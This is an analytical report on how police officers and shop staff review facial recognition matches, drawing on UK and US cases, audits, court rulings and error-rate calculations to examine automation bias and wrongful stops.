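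Only 779 people answered the survey, or 13% of those eligible, which implies that there are about 6,000 eligible users. About a third of the respondents, or 260 people, were wrong or unsure about the status of a match. The share among all eligible users could be as low as 4%, if everyone who didn't respond knows the rule, or above 90%, if none of them does. The true share is presumably far from both extremes, and people who answer a survey about a tool may know more about it than their colleagues. Still, even 260 such users are enough to matter, given 25,000 searches a month.

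### Alvi Choudhury's arrest

According to Liberty Investigates' *The rise of facial recognition policing*, two police officers arrested Alvi Choudhury, a 26-year-old software engineer, at his home in Southampton in January 2026. The arrest was for a burglary in Milton Keynes, a town more than 100 miles away that he had never visited. He had been working at the time of the burglary.

Hampshire officers made the arrest, but Thames Valley Police were investigating the burglary and had run a face search on CCTV footage of the burglar. Choudhury spent nearly ten hours in custody, much of it waiting for Thames Valley officers to come and question him, and was released at 2am.

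Thames Valley Police apologised for the distress but defended the arrest. In a statement that appears in *Mistaken arrest victim says police were laughing*, the force said the investigating officers made the decision based on their "own visual assessment" that Choudhury matched the man in the footage, after the software had matched him. The force also denied that racial profiling influenced the officers.

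It is unclear how much the officers' assessment could add. The software had already picked Choudhury because he resembled the burglar, so an officer who finds that the two faces look alike has mostly confirmed that the software can find similar faces.

The experiment by Edakoth and colleagues allows a rough estimate of how reliable an officer's approval of a match is. Their volunteers accepted 67% of the true matches and 21% of the false matches in the strictest band. Suppose a match is equally likely to be right or wrong before an officer with the same record reviews it. If she approves it, the probability that it is right should rise to 0.67 / (0.67 + 0.21), or about 76%. That is a good reason to investigate the person further, but there is still about a one in four chance that the match is wrong.

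The check is more useful when an officer is willing to reject the match, and Choudhury says there were many differences to notice. According to Eastern Eye's *UK police wrongly arrest Asian man in Southampton after facial recognition error*, he told reporters that the burglar looked about ten years younger than him and had lighter skin, a bigger nose, smaller lips and no beard.

Some of these differences would not have ruled Choudhury out, because a man can shave and skin can look lighter under a bright lamp. The database photograph was also several years old. Police had taken it in 2021, when he was about 21 and they arrested him by mistake in another case. The differences in the noses and lips are harder to explain, unless the footage was too poor to show those features properly, and footage that poor could not support an arrest.

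Police seem to have realised the mistake once they saw him in person. Choudhury says officers laughed while he was in the cell because they would never have arrested him, and that the officers who came to interview him said beforehand that they knew he was not the burglar. If he is right, the most reliable visual check in the case took place after he had spent hours in a cell. The Hampshire officers who came to his door could also see his face, but they were making the arrest for another force, much like the Florida deputy who told Robert Dillon that the investigation was "all Jacksonville".

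The force said the arrest was based on the visual assessment. Under the Home Office's procedure, officers should first have looked for evidence that did not depend on Choudhury's face, because an arrest is an operational decision. They could have asked him or his employer whether he was at work. On the published facts, they seem to have skipped this step.

Police never charged Choudhury after the arrest in 2021, but they kept his photograph. His solicitor, Gould (2026), points out in *Big Brother can't watch what he can't see* that the law strictly regulates how long police may keep DNA and fingerprints, but that they can hold custody photographs indefinitely. One mistaken arrest therefore left Choudhury's photograph available to later searches. HMICFRS also found that forces could still search some photographs they should have deleted under the existing rules. An operator who sees one of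 these photographs has no particular reason to suspect that it should have been deleted.

Choudhury's lawyers are claiming damages from Thames Valley Police for false imprisonment and for breaches of data protection, privacy and equality law, according to Doughty Street Chambers' *Automated facial recognition software*. The claim places responsibility on the force, which made the visual assessment, and not on the people who chose the algorithm and its threshold, although there was reason to worry about both.

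### Uneven errors

The National Physical Laboratory, the UK's national measurement institute, tested the Police National Database's facial recognition algorithm and reported the results in *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025). At the setting police use, the algorithm found the right person in more than 99% of searches when that person was in the set of images searched. The Home Office says that, at the same setting, the algorithm was also more likely to return wrong faces from some demographic groups "in a limited set of circumstances".

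The figures that caused alarm come from a lower threshold, which a news report in the AI Incident Database calls "a lower setting". They are false positive identification rates, for searches where the right face is not in the gallery. The last two columns below are calculated from these rates, and the final column assumes that a reviewer catches nine in ten false matches, whatever the person's ethnicity.

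| Group | False positive rate | Searches returning a wrong face, per 10,000 | Wrong results the reviewer accepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 0.04% | 4 | 0.4 |
| Asian | 4% | 400 | 40 |
| Black | 5.5% | 550 | 55 |
| Black men | 0.4% | 40 | 4 |
| Black women | 9.9% | 990 | 99 |

Even a reviewer who was equally accurate for both groups would approve 100 times as many false matches for Asian people as for white people. To approve equal numbers, the reviewer would have to catch 999 in every 1,000 false matches of Asian faces, and no group in the experiments came close to that. A white reviewer might catch fewer, because people find faces of another race harder to compare.

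A reviewer may also learn from experience to trust the software too much. Suppose that half of the people police search for have a custody photograph, and that the software finds 99% of them. With these error rates, a search that returns anybody would return only the wrong person about once in 2,500 times for white suspects and about once in 11 times for Black women. A reviewer who mostly handles white suspects could go for months without seeing the software make a mistake, like the students in Kent whose labels were always right at first, and then give the same trust to a match for a Black woman, which is much less reliable.

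Error rates depend on the images and the size of the gallery, so the NPL's percentages cannot be applied directly to PND searches. The gap between groups may also be smaller at the setting police use.

Police could have made the reviewer's job easier by keeping a higher match threshold. After the NPL found the problem in 2024, they raised the threshold, which reduced both false and successful matches. The National Police Chiefs' Council told chief constables about the change that November, then lowered the threshold again later that month in response to what Biometric Update calls operational feedback. Liberty says some forces lobbied to keep the biased system because the more accurate version gave them fewer matches.

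A reasonable argument for the lower threshold is that a missed match can leave a rapist unidentified, while an operator can reject a false match in a few minutes. But this argument depends on operators and investigators rejecting most of the false matches, and the lower threshold produces more of them, especially for women and for Black and Asian people.

Newer software would also have helped. The PND uses an old version, and Biometric Update's *UK facial recognition bias report reveals Home Office using outdated Cognitec software* finds that the manufacturer's later algorithms have much smaller gaps between groups. The Home Office has bought another company's algorithm, which it says has no significant demographic variation at suitable settings, and plans to make it available in 2027.

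### The police reply

When it published the NPL's results on 4 December 2025, the Home Office said police were confident that "established training, processes and operational practices protect the public from the identified bias". It said that a trained user and an investigating officer had always had to look at every potential match, and that police had reissued the training and guidance to remind users of this.

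The reply correctly distinguishes an algorithm's error rate from the rate of wrongful arrests. Most false matches probably never reach an investigator or lead to an arrest. Police and crime commissioners, the elected officials who oversee forces, agreed that there was no evidence of harm in any individual case, but they called this "more by luck than design", according to Gould's *How My Client Alvi Choudhury Was Wrongfully Arrested* (2026). Police arrested Choudhury five weeks after the Home Office's assurance.

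Later evidence further weakens the reply, which depends on training that most of the surveyed users could not recall having in the past year and on a corroboration rule that some investigators did not know. Amanda Blakeman, who leads on the PND for the police chiefs, responded to the inspection by saying that matches are leads and that investigators "must carry out further checks before taking action". She stated the rule accurately, but the inspectors had complained that officers did not always follow it.

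HMICFRS could not establish with certainty whether the bias had contributed to any wrongful arrest. This is nearly impossible to prove in an individual case, because white people get false matches too, but the rates allow a rough estimate of the share of false matches due to the bias. If the search that matched Choudhury had used the setting behind the published figures, an Asian man would have been about 100 times as likely to get a false match as a white man, so about 99 in 100 false matches of Asian men would not have happened at the rate for white men. It is unclear how close the setting in his case was to that one, and the true share could be much lower. But even if Asian people were only three times as likely as white people to get a false match, two in three of their false matches would be due to the difference.

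The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), which enforces data protection law, might have pressed the point if it had known about the bias sooner. It said in its *Statement on the National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) that it had learned of the bias only the week before, despite regular contact with the Home Office and police.

### The Information Commissioner's audits

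In August 2026 the ICO published findings from its own audits of facial recognition use at five police forces, making 107 recommendations in total, according to Local Government Lawyer's *Police forces must make sure there is clear senior oversight for staff*. The ICO found gaps in senior oversight, training, record-keeping and how responsibilities were defined. Infosecurity Magazine's *ICO Urges Police to Improve Data Governance in Facial Recognition Rollouts* reports that forces complied better when using live cameras than when searching saved images. This may be because live cameras attract far more public attention than searches of custody photographs, which police have carried out quietly since 2013.

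The ICO's audit of the Metropolitan Police, published in November, reached a similar conclusion. It made 18 recommendations on saved-image searches and 11 on live cameras, and all three urgent recommendations concerned the searches, according to Biometric Update's *ICO flags urgent oversight gaps in Met Police retrospective facial recognition*. The force's data protection officer, who checks that it handles personal data lawfully, seemed "detached from the oversight and management" of the searches. The ICO also could not confirm that investigators were following the rules on how long to keep probe images. Keeping them too long is a privacy problem, but a force also needs enough of a record for someone to check a disputed match.

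In its audit, the ICO gave both uses an overall rating of "reasonable" assurance and found that the force had policies and assessed the technology regularly. A data protection audit is a limited test of human judgement, because a force could have all the right policies and records but operators who are poor at comparing faces.

Staff told the ICO that they search the PND only when the Met's own system has failed to find anyone, but the force had not properly documented this process. The gap matters because the order of the searches affects how much to trust a match. Searching the smaller collection first is sensible because it spares people elsewhere in the country from unnecessary searches. But it also means that the culprits most likely to be in the Met's own photographs are no longer among those an operator searches for in the PND. Some of those who remain will have no custody photograph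 anywhere, so any match for them will be false. An investigator who receives a name from the PND should therefore know that the first search found nobody.

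## Live facial recognition on British streets

After a search of custody photographs, an investigator can spend days looking for other evidence before anyone makes an arrest. When a live camera picks out a face, officers have seconds to decide whether to stop the person, who is already walking away. Police usually find out whether the match was right by stopping the person and asking for proof of identity.

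### From the camera to the stop

London's Metropolitan Police (the Met) has used live facial recognition since 2016. In *R (Thompson and Carlo) v Commissioner of Police for the Metropolis*, a High Court judgment on the Met's policy, Holgate and Farbey (2026) describe a camera that covers a small area, called the zone of recognition, and software that compares every face in it with a watchlist. The watchlist averaged about 15,500 people between September 2024 and May 2025.

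An operator watches the video, in which the software blurs every face that has not triggered an alert. Specially trained "engagement officers" compare the two pictures in the alert and decide whether the match is "viable" and what to do. If they decide to approach the person, somebody has to find that person in the crowd. On one day in November 2024, an average of 97 faces a minute passed the camera at the Westfield shopping centre in Shepherd's Bush.

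*Independent Report on the London Metropolitan Police Service's Trial* (Fussey and Murray, 2019) found that the time available to check a match depends partly on where officers stand. At a shopping centre in Stratford, officers stood under the cameras or a few metres behind them, so anyone who triggered an alert walked past them within seconds. Officers further away would have given their colleagues in the control room longer to compare the pictures, but would have been more likely to lose the person. In Soho just before Christmas, one alert showed only a man's face, so the control room could describe him over the radio only as a man in his 20s with blond hair. Officers never found him.

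### What happened in the Met's trials

Fussey, a sociologist, and Murray, a human rights lawyer, studied the last six of the Met's ten trial deployments, between June 2018 and February 2019. Researchers sat in the control rooms and spoke to officers on the street. The software produced 42 alerts that they could analyse. The table adds up their alert-by-alert results for each place. Each place had two days of deployment.

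| Place | Alerts | Rejected | Lost in the crowd | Stopped, wrong person | Stopped, right person |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stratford | 5 | 0 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Soho | 14 | 8 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Romford | 23 | 8 | 2 | 7 | 6 |
| Total | 42 | 16 | 4 | 14 | 8 |

Officers rejected 38% of the 42 alerts. They stopped 22 people, of whom 14 (64%) were not the person on the watchlist. Only eight alerts were confirmed as correct. The number of correct alerts could be a little higher, since nobody checked the identity of the people officers lost or decided not to stop.

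In Stratford, officers accepted every alert and were wrong every time. They first rejected one about halfway through the third day, when the software had matched a passer-by to a much older woman. After that they rejected alerts more often, and Fussey and Murray thought the officers were growing more confident in their own judgement. A run of false alerts would plausibly teach officers to look harder. By contrast, the students in Kent came to trust labels that had always been right.

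Even a correct match could lead to a pointless stop. In Romford, officers stopped a person the software had correctly recognised, but the watchlist was out of date and the courts had already dealt with the case.

A higher threshold for alerts might have prevented more wrong stops than the officers did. The Met set the threshold at 0.55, and all nine people whom officers wrongly stopped in Soho and Romford scored 0.60 or less. At 0.61, the software would have raised only seven of the alerts analysed in those two places, six correct ones and one that officers rejected. But it is easy to pick a good threshold after seeing the results, and this one would have missed two of the eight people whom police correctly identified.

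### The "presumption to intervene"

Fussey and Murray describe a "presumption to intervene", meaning that police tended to stop the person flagged by the system even when the officers reviewing the match had doubts.

Sometimes control room staff radioed a description to officers on the street while still deciding whether the match was credible. This gave reviewers time to think and street officers a better chance of keeping the person in sight. But the street officers tried to stop the person every time, even when the reviewers went on to reject the match. On the last day in Romford, officers began intervening whenever those in the van disagreed.

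Street officers in Romford also received alerts on handheld devices at the same time as the control room. The Met intended the devices partly as a second check, but street officers never used them to reject a match that the control room had accepted. They did often overrule the control room when it rejected a match. The devices also displayed possible matches that scored below the threshold.

On that last day, street officers with these devices made the decisive choice to stop someone at least five times. Two of the people were on the watchlist, and three, including a 14-year-old boy in school uniform, were not. Five plainclothes officers surrounded the boy and led him by the wrists into a side street. The control room later judged that the match was not credible.

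Whether a second reviewer protects people depends on how the two opinions are combined. Suppose each reviewer independently accepts 21% of false matches, like the volunteers in the strictest band of the 2026 experiment. If both must agree, about 4% of false matches lead to a stop (0.21²). If either can order a stop, the share rises to about 38% (1 − 0.79²), which is worse than with a single reviewer. The Met's process in Romford was close to the second arrangement.

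The second arrangement also finds more wanted people. If reviewers accepted true matches as often as the volunteers did, 89% of those matches would lead to a stop, against 45% if both reviewers had to agree. Something similar happened during the trials in Soho, when one officer left the van at once to stop somebody while colleagues were concluding that the person looked the wrong age for the match. The match was correct. Police looking for a dangerous offender may reasonably prefer this rule even though it produces more wrong stops.

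A presumption to intervene is different from automation bias. An officer may doubt the match but stop the person anyway, because a short conversation seems less harmful than letting a wanted person go. Making officers better at comparing faces would do little to prevent such stops.

The argument is reasonable if the stop is a short conversation, but the boy in Romford had a much worse experience. Officers could also arrest anyone who refused to give fingerprints in the street and take them to a police station to identify them, where the person would have to prove the software wrong.

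Officers also heard conflicting messages about how far to trust an alert. Every briefing reminded them that an alert could not confirm anyone's identity. But at one briefing, an officer said the system was "100% effective in spotting those uploaded into the system".

### Who looks suspicious near a camera

Fussey later wrote about the London and South Wales trials with Bethan Davies and Martin Innes, who had evaluated the Welsh one. In *"Assisted" facial recognition and the reinvention of suspicion and discretion in digital policing* (2021), they argue that officers' discretion shapes what the technology can do, and that the technology shapes whom officers suspect. An officer on patrol usually becomes suspicious of someone because of what she sees them do. With live facial recognition, she may get an alert before she looks at the person.

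The first day in Romford shows that the cameras could also create suspicion without an alert. Police made eight arrests, but only two followed a camera alert. One of the others had used a hood to hide their face from the cameras. An officer found this suspicious and checked the person's face with a handheld device, which returned a correct match for a serious offence. Police arrested three more people for drug offences after two ran down a side street near the cameras and the third avoided the van. The remaining two were suspected shoplifters whom security guards had caught nearby.

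These arrests don't on their own show that the officers' suspicions were justified, because they leave out everyone who avoided the cameras for privacy and whom police stopped and then let go. People had little reason to think avoiding the cameras was wrong, since the Met was presenting the deployments as a trial that relied on public consent.

Silkie Carlo, the director of Big Brother Watch, says this attitude persisted in February 2024. In a witness statement, she described asking an officer near London Bridge why he had tried to stop a passer-by with a covered face. He accepted that covering one's face was legal but called it "suspicious activity". The High Court refused to admit the statement as evidence because the case was about the Met's written policy, not how officers applied it.

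### Fewer false alerts since the trials

The software now raises far fewer false alerts. The Met's figures come from its evidence to the High Court.

| Period | Threshold | False alerts |
|---|---|---|
| 1 January to 10 September 2024 | 0.60 until June, then 0.62 and 0.64 | 2.1% of alerts |
| 11 September to 31 December 2024 | 0.64 | None in 453 alerts |
| 1 January to 10 October 2025 | 0.64 | 12 |

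The higher threshold probably explains part of the improvement. The force has also used the NEC-3 algorithm since January 2020, and its scores may not be comparable with those from the trials. A run of 453 alerts without an error doesn't prove that errors have stopped, because there would still be about a 5% chance of such a run if one alert in 150 were false.

Other forces report similar progress. Biometric Update's *Facial recognition cost, false alerts for Wales police falling over time* covers more than 150 deployments by South Wales Police since 2017, which led to 93 arrests. At the port of Holyhead in November 2025, cameras for immigration enforcement scanned about 7,500 faces without a false alert, according to Biometric Update's *No false alerts in UK PoC of live facial recognition*. That sample is too small to show much, because even at the Met's rate for most of 2024, one false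 alert for every 33,435 faces, the expected number would be only about 0.2.

All these figures mainly measure the software. The Met's evidence gives only one clue to how well officers now judge the software's alerts. In 2025, officers engaged with the wrong person after eight of the 12 false alerts and did not engage with the person after the other four. In the trials, officers rejected 16 alerts and wrongly stopped 14 people, so they may have filtered out about half the false alerts, compared with a third in 2025.

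Twelve alerts are too few to show that officers have become worse at the job, and police may have lost sight of some of the four people. The task has also become harder, because a stricter threshold leaves mostly close lookalikes, as in the experiment by Edakoth and colleagues. To measure officers' judgement properly, a force would also have to count the correct alerts they reject and record how long they had to decide.

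Fussey and Murray suggested measuring whether officers are more likely to accept an alert after a long quiet spell. On one day in Stratford, the software raised a single alert in ten hours. Control room staff went from boredom to sudden activity, and officers stopped the wrong person.

### Which error rate matters to an officer

Police can report the same false alerts as a tiny percentage of faces scanned or a much larger percentage of alerts. The WA Police Force's *Live Facial Recognition Technology* says that Western Australia's police tested live cameras for five months from June 2026 and arrested more than 120 people in that period. *Facial recognition trial targets Swan* (Mould, 2026) reports that the cameras scanned 131,478 faces and raised 33 alerts in the first week. One of those alerts was false, according to Sydney Criminal Lawyers' *Unreliable Facial Recognition Technology Will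 Soon Be Used by Police Nationwide*, which is less than 0.001% of the faces scanned but about 3% of the alerts.

The single mistake was 0.0008% of the faces but 3% of the 33 alerts. The lower figure is useful to a shopper who wants to know how likely the cameras are to flag her by mistake. An officer judging whether an alert is right needs the higher one, because the 131,445 people who walked past without triggering an alert have no bearing on whether this match is correct.

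One false alert is too few for a reliable estimate, so the long-run share of alerts that are false in Western Australia could be well below 1% or above 10%. The Met's figures for most of 2024 show a similar gap between the share of faces that triggered a false alert (0.003%) and the share of alerts that were false (2.1%).

The share of false alerts also depends on who is in the crowd. Let *p* be the share of passers-by who are on the watchlist, *t* the chance that the software recognises one of them, and *r* the chance that it wrongly flags anybody else. Then:

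share of alerts that are false = (1 − *p*)*r* / [(1 − *p*)*r* + *pt*]

In the laboratory tests that the Home Office cites, the software recognised 89% of people on the watchlist and wrongly flagged at most one in 6,000 of those who were not. At those rates, 16% of alerts are false in a place where one passer-by in 1,000 is on the watchlist, and 65% are false where only one in 10,000 is. The software performs equally well in both places, but an officer in the second should be much more sceptical of an alert. The Met's false alert rate on the street has been lower than in the laboratory, so the real percentages should be lower too, but they would still vary from place to place.

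This is one good reason to put cameras where wanted people are likely to be. It also means officers cannot simply transfer the trust they built up at a busy crime hotspot to a deployment elsewhere.

Officers are likely to come to trust the system, because nearly every alert they see may be correct. Some successes are also very public. Biometric Update's *Western Australia's LFR trial draws criticism over privacy risks, limited consultation* describes a press conference by the state's police commissioner during which an alert led officers to a woman in the crowd who was wanted for failing to appear in court. Even a mistake can look like a success. Officers in Soho arrested the first person they stopped, who was not the one on the watchlist but turned out to be wanted for something else.

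After many correct alerts, an officer has little incentive to examine the next one closely. If 97 alerts in 100 are correct, she will be right 97 times by accepting them all. If she judges each pair of faces herself, she will probably reject some wanted people, as the volunteers in the 2026 experiment did. Her supervisor is more likely to complain if she lets a wanted man go than if she politely questions the wrong one. But if she accepts every alert, her review does not protect the three people the software wrongly flagged. A force could test for this by showing officers known false alerts during training and counting how many they reject.

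### The "human failsafe" in Bridges

South Wales Police relied on officers' review as a legal defence in the Court of Appeal case *R (Bridges) v Chief Constable of South Wales Police* (2020). Ed Bridges had challenged the force's use of live facial recognition, although he was not on a watchlist and officers had never stopped him. One of his arguments was that the force had not properly considered whether its software made more mistakes with women and people from ethnic minorities. He based this on the public sector equality duty, which requires public bodies to give proper thought to discrimination and equality when they make decisions.

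The force replied that there was a "human failsafe". Two people, including at least one police officer, had to decide to act on the match before the force intervened.

The judges in *Bridges* gave two reasons why having an officer check each match was not enough to meet the equality duty. The duty concerns the process a public body follows, not whether its eventual decision is right. People also make mistakes, particularly when identifying faces, which is why judges in criminal trials must warn juries about identification evidence.

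The point about process is stronger because it would hold even if officers were excellent at comparing faces. Each officer sees one alert at a time and cannot tell whether the software makes more mistakes with some groups than with others. As with searches of custody photographs, if officers rejected the same share of false matches in every group, any gap between the groups would remain. To discover such a gap, a force has to test the software or obtain reliable tests from someone else, and South Wales Police had not done enough to find out whether one existed.

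The court held that human review could not replace the force's own inquiry into possible bias. It did not find that the software was biased or that human review was useless. The Met has since commissioned the National Physical Laboratory to test its system. Lindsey Chiswick, a senior Met official, told the High Court that the laboratory had found no statistically significant differences in accuracy by race or gender, and nobody in the case disputed this.

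Bridges also won on privacy. The force's policies did not make clear enough who could go on a watchlist and contained no criteria for where to put the cameras. The Court of Appeal concluded that this left too much to individual officers, although it considered the effect on Bridges himself negligible.

### Shaun Thompson's stop

On 23 February 2024, Shaun Thompson walked past the Metropolitan Police's facial recognition cameras near London Bridge. Thompson, a 39-year-old Black man, volunteers with Street Fathers, a group that tries to keep young people away from violence. The software matched him to his brother, who was on the watchlist because a court had issued a warrant for his arrest. The brother was accused of breaching bail after allegedly seriously injuring Thompson.

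Officers doubted that Thompson was the man on the watchlist, but they still questioned him and made him prove who he was. When he refused to give his fingerprints, they threatened to arrest him. They let him go after he had shown them a picture of his passport on his phone and they had checked police records about his brother.

The presumption to intervene, which Fussey and Murray had described five years earlier, seems to explain this stop better than automation bias does, because the officers did not simply believe the software. They had doubts but stopped Thompson anyway, and the burden was on him to resolve them.

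His case also shows why an average error rate can mislead. The Met's rate of one false alert in 33,435 faces does not describe the risk to a man who closely resembles someone on the watchlist. Thompson could set off the same alert every time he passed a camera, for as long as his brother was on the list. Having a second officer compare the pictures might not help much, since brothers can look alike to people too. The records and the passport were more useful because they did not depend on his face.

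### What the High Court decided about officers' discretion

Thompson and Carlo sued the Met in May 2024. The force then reviewed its policy and published a new one that September. The parties settled the claims about the old policy, with a payment to Thompson, so the court did not have to decide whether the old policy had been lawful when officers stopped him. The remaining claim was about whether the new policy complied with the rights to privacy, free expression and peaceful assembly.

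The claimants argued that the Met's policy gave officers too much choice over where to put the cameras. They did not argue that live facial recognition is always unlawful, or that the Met's use of it was disproportionate. In law, a policy must not leave so much to the people applying it that its scope depends on their will. Holgate and Farbey explain that this tests whether officers can act arbitrarily, and that a policy that gives them broad discretion can still pass.

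Much of the evidence was about how much of London the cameras could cover. A mathematician for the claimants estimated that between 62% and 85% of the area, depending on the method, fell within or near a crime hotspot. The Met said that 7.6% of London was both in a hotspot and physically suitable for cameras. The judges thought none of these figures settled the legal question, since a policy could cover most of a city without being arbitrary.

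On 21 April 2026, the judges dismissed the claim. The policy allows cameras only at hotspots, for certain security operations, or where police have specific intelligence that a wanted person is likely to be present. It sets out who may go on each watchlist. A senior officer must decide that each deployment is proportionate, and commanders must supervise it. The judges considered this very different from the South Wales policy, and from a system that would depend on an individual officer's whim.

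The judges said much less about the discretion of an officer who has just received an alert. They noted that, under the policy, an alert must not automatically lead to an engagement and does not by itself justify an arrest, search or detention. But the same part of the policy sets a "general expectation" that officers will engage with the person, subject to their assessment of the match and any risk.

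On a fair reading, officers can still reject a match they do not find credible. But when they are unsure, the "general expectation" could push them towards a stop, much like the practice in Romford of intervening when officers disagreed. The court did not have to consider whether this happens, because the claimants had challenged only the choice of locations. They made no claim under the equality duty, and the judges found their racial discrimination argument too thin to affect the result. Page (2026) observes in *The legality of police live facial recognition policy* that the challenge's narrow framing left significant questions unanswered.

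The claimants in both court cases wanted to limit individual officers' discretion. Such limits make sense for deciding where to put cameras and whom to look for, but a person wrongly flagged by the software needs an officer who is free to let them walk past and willing to do so when she has doubts. The Met could support that choice by telling officers they may let a doubtful match go, or by having them read the wanted person's record before they approach. However, reading the record takes time, and the person may disappear into the crowd before the officer finishes.

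## Shop staff and immigration officers acting on a match

When a police camera raises an alert, the officers in the street usually have colleagues who also look at the two pictures. At Rite Aid, an American pharmacy chain, the employee who received the match acted on it without a separate reviewer. Immigration officers in the United States now act on matches from a phone app in the same way.

### Rite Aid's watchlist

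The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, sued Rite Aid in December 2023. Rite Aid settled without admitting or denying the allegations, though Progressive Grocer reports that the company disagrees with those about facial recognition. No court has tested the allegations, but many of the figures in the complaint (FTC, 2023) come from records kept by Rite Aid's own employees.

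Rite Aid's watchlist listed people it suspected of crimes in its shops and some whom the police were looking for. The company trained security staff to "push for as many enrollments as possible", and the list grew to at least tens of thousands of people. Staff took pictures for the list from CCTV and the facial recognition cameras, or with their phones. Some photographed driving licences or a video monitor. Company policy called for even lighting and a face turned towards the camera, but staff regularly ignored these rules. One employee told the vendor that most of the images from the facial recognition cameras were inadequate, partly because many of the crimes happened at night. Rite Aid generally kept the pictures indefinitely.

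When a shopper's face scored above a threshold that Rite Aid had chosen with its vendors, the software sent an alert to employees' work phones. The alert showed the stored picture, the new picture and an instruction. For most people on the list, the instruction was "Approach and Identify", which meant asking the person to leave and calling the police if they refused. Other instructions were to call 911, to escort a patient to the pharmacy, or to watch the person and offer customer service. Rite Aid told employees to follow the instruction if they believed the match was accurate, which formally left the decision to each employee.

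Rite Aid's alerts generally left out the similarity score. Stewart and Kukucka recommend hiding scores from reviewers, but without them, employees could not tell which alerts had low scores and were more likely to be false. A higher threshold would have kept the weakest matches off employees' phones while still hiding the scores.

### What the employees could not see

Between December 2019 and July 2020, employees recorded thousands of false alerts, although they recorded no outcome for about two-thirds of alerts. More than 5,000 alerts came from shops over 100 miles from the one that had added the person to the list. One picture set off more than 900 alerts in five days, in over 130 shops from New York to Los Angeles.

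An employee in Philadelphia saw only a single alert showing two faces. She had no way of knowing that the same person had apparently just walked into a shop in California. That was the best reason to doubt the match, but the company did not check its data for it.

In May 2020, Rite Aid staff in the Bronx added a picture to the company's facial recognition list. By July it had produced over 1,000 alerts, more than 99% of them in or near Los Angeles. Employees recorded outcomes for fewer than 3% of these alerts. Every recorded outcome was "Bad Match", but Rite Aid left the picture on the list.

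Rite Aid's policy called for one or two hours of training, but in nearly all cases the company did not check that employees had received it. The materials often covered only how to use the app and add people to the list. According to the FTC, nobody taught employees how to compare two faces, how to judge image quality, or how bias affects such comparisons.

Employees had one identity check, which was to call out the name on the alert before asking the person to leave. This was weak because a thief could ignore his own name. By July 2020 it was also usually impossible, because most entries on the list had no name. Employees recorded thousands of cases in which they asked someone to leave after a match to a nameless entry.

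In one case, the software matched a Black woman to a picture that employees described as "a white lady with blonde hair". The employees called the police and asked the woman to leave before they realised the mistake. Anyone who compared the pictures should have noticed it, so the employees presumably acted before looking properly. The cause could be automation bias, or it could be obedience, since the alert came from their employer and included an instruction.

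But employees used their discretion to treat people more harshly than the company had asked. When the instruction was to observe a person or offer customer service, they recorded asking the person to leave more often than observing them. Rite Aid knew about such breaches and, the FTC alleges, did nothing to improve training or supervision.

Rite Aid employees followed innocent customers around shops, searched them, accused them of theft in front of their children or employers, and stopped them from buying medicine. They stopped and searched an 11-year-old girl after a false match, and her mother missed work because the girl was so distressed. The FTC argues that these harms fell unevenly. About 80% of all Rite Aid shops were in areas where white people were the largest group, but only about 40% of those with facial recognition were. Alerts in mainly Black or Asian areas were also significantly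 more likely to have low scores.

Rite Aid never asked either of its vendors for evidence of accuracy. The first vendor disclaimed all responsibility for misidentification in its contract, and the second labelled its alerts a "PROBABLE match" and advised discretion. The vendors thus left the risk with Rite Aid, which relied on employees who may have had no training to judge the matches.

### What the FTC ordered

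The *Decision and Order* (FTC, 2024), issued on 5 March, bans Rite Aid from using facial recognition in its shops for five years. It also requires the company to delete the pictures it had collected and any algorithms built from them.

If Rite Aid used such a system after the ban, it would first have to test it in realistic conditions, including the employees' role, and measure whether its errors varied by race, sex, age or disability. It could not use the system without sound scientific evidence that the matches were likely to be accurate. Employees would need training at least once a year in judging matches and in human biases, including automation bias. For every match, the company would have to record whether it had judged the match wrong and what employees did in response. If an employee's use of the system put customers at greater risk, the company would have to remove that employee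 from operating it.

Rite Aid would also have to check its list each month and remove any picture linked to two or more false matches. This less prominent rule may protect more people than the training does. Two recorded false matches would have been enough to remove the picture from the Bronx, which employees in Los Angeles instead had to reject hundreds of times. The rule works only if employees follow the requirement to record false matches.

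Customers would also get written notice before or at the time of any action that could harm them, unless safety concerns prevented it. The notice would have to explain how the action related to the match and how to complain. Rite Aid would then have seven days to acknowledge a complaint and another 30 to say whether the match was wrong. This is far better than telling customers nothing, but it gives them no way to stop the action. A woman wrongly turned away from the pharmacy could still wait five weeks for an answer.

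Rite Aid closed its last shops in October 2025, so the order now matters mainly as a model for other retailers.

### The wrong man in Sainsbury's

On 27 January 2026, Warren Rajah was shopping at a Sainsbury's supermarket in south London when two managers and a security guard surrounded him in the aisle. They took his shopping and walked him out. According to Paul's *Sainsbury's apologises after kicking innocent man out of supermarket*, Rajah told LBC that staff did not admit a mistake and told him to email a company he had never heard of.

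Facewatch, which supplies the cameras and lets retailers share a watchlist, asked Rajah for a copy of his passport and a photograph, then told him he was not on its database. That alone does not rule out a software error, because the software can still falsely match a person who is not on a watchlist with someone who is.

The companies' statements to The Independent, reported in *Sainsbury's shopper felt like a 'criminal' after facial recognition error*, are better evidence. Facewatch said that Rajah had not triggered an alert and that an employee had approached the wrong customer. Sainsbury's agreed. The man on the watchlist was in the shop at the same time, which would explain the confusion. Both companies have an interest in defending the technology, and outsiders cannot inspect the alert. On the published facts, though, staff approached Rajah by mistake after the software had correctly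 identified the man on the watchlist.

Here, someone had to connect the face in an alert with a person in the shop and chose the wrong person, which is a different mistake from the ones at Rite Aid. People are not especially good at this kind of matching, as the tests of Australian passport officers showed.

Facewatch advertises its matching as 99.98% accurate. According to IBTimes UK's *Sainsbury's AI Facial Recognition Flags Innocent Shopper as Shoplifter*, the figure covers two algorithms and a human check, but nothing after the alert reaches the shop worker's device. The human reviewer checks the match before staff receive the alert and cannot see whom they approach. Facewatch sent 297,433 alerts to British retailers in the first half of 2026. If 99.98% means that two alerts in 10,000 are false, about 60 of those were false. That estimate excludes cases in which the alert was correct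 but staff approached the wrong shopper, and nobody has published how many there were.

In other British cases, it is less clear whether the software or staff were at fault. On 6 August 2026, managers at the Sainsbury's in East Dulwich refused to serve Matt Arnold, a comedy promoter, because of an incident earlier that week. On his way out, he saw his face ringed in red on a monitor. The software may have matched him, or the screen may simply outline every face. Both companies denied that the software was at fault, and Sainsbury's blamed human error. Big Brother Watch's *Ex-police officer wrongly flagged as a shoplifter in shop using facial recognition* reports that staff at a Budgens shop told a former police officer to leave, but does not establish whether the alert was false or staff had confused her with someone else.

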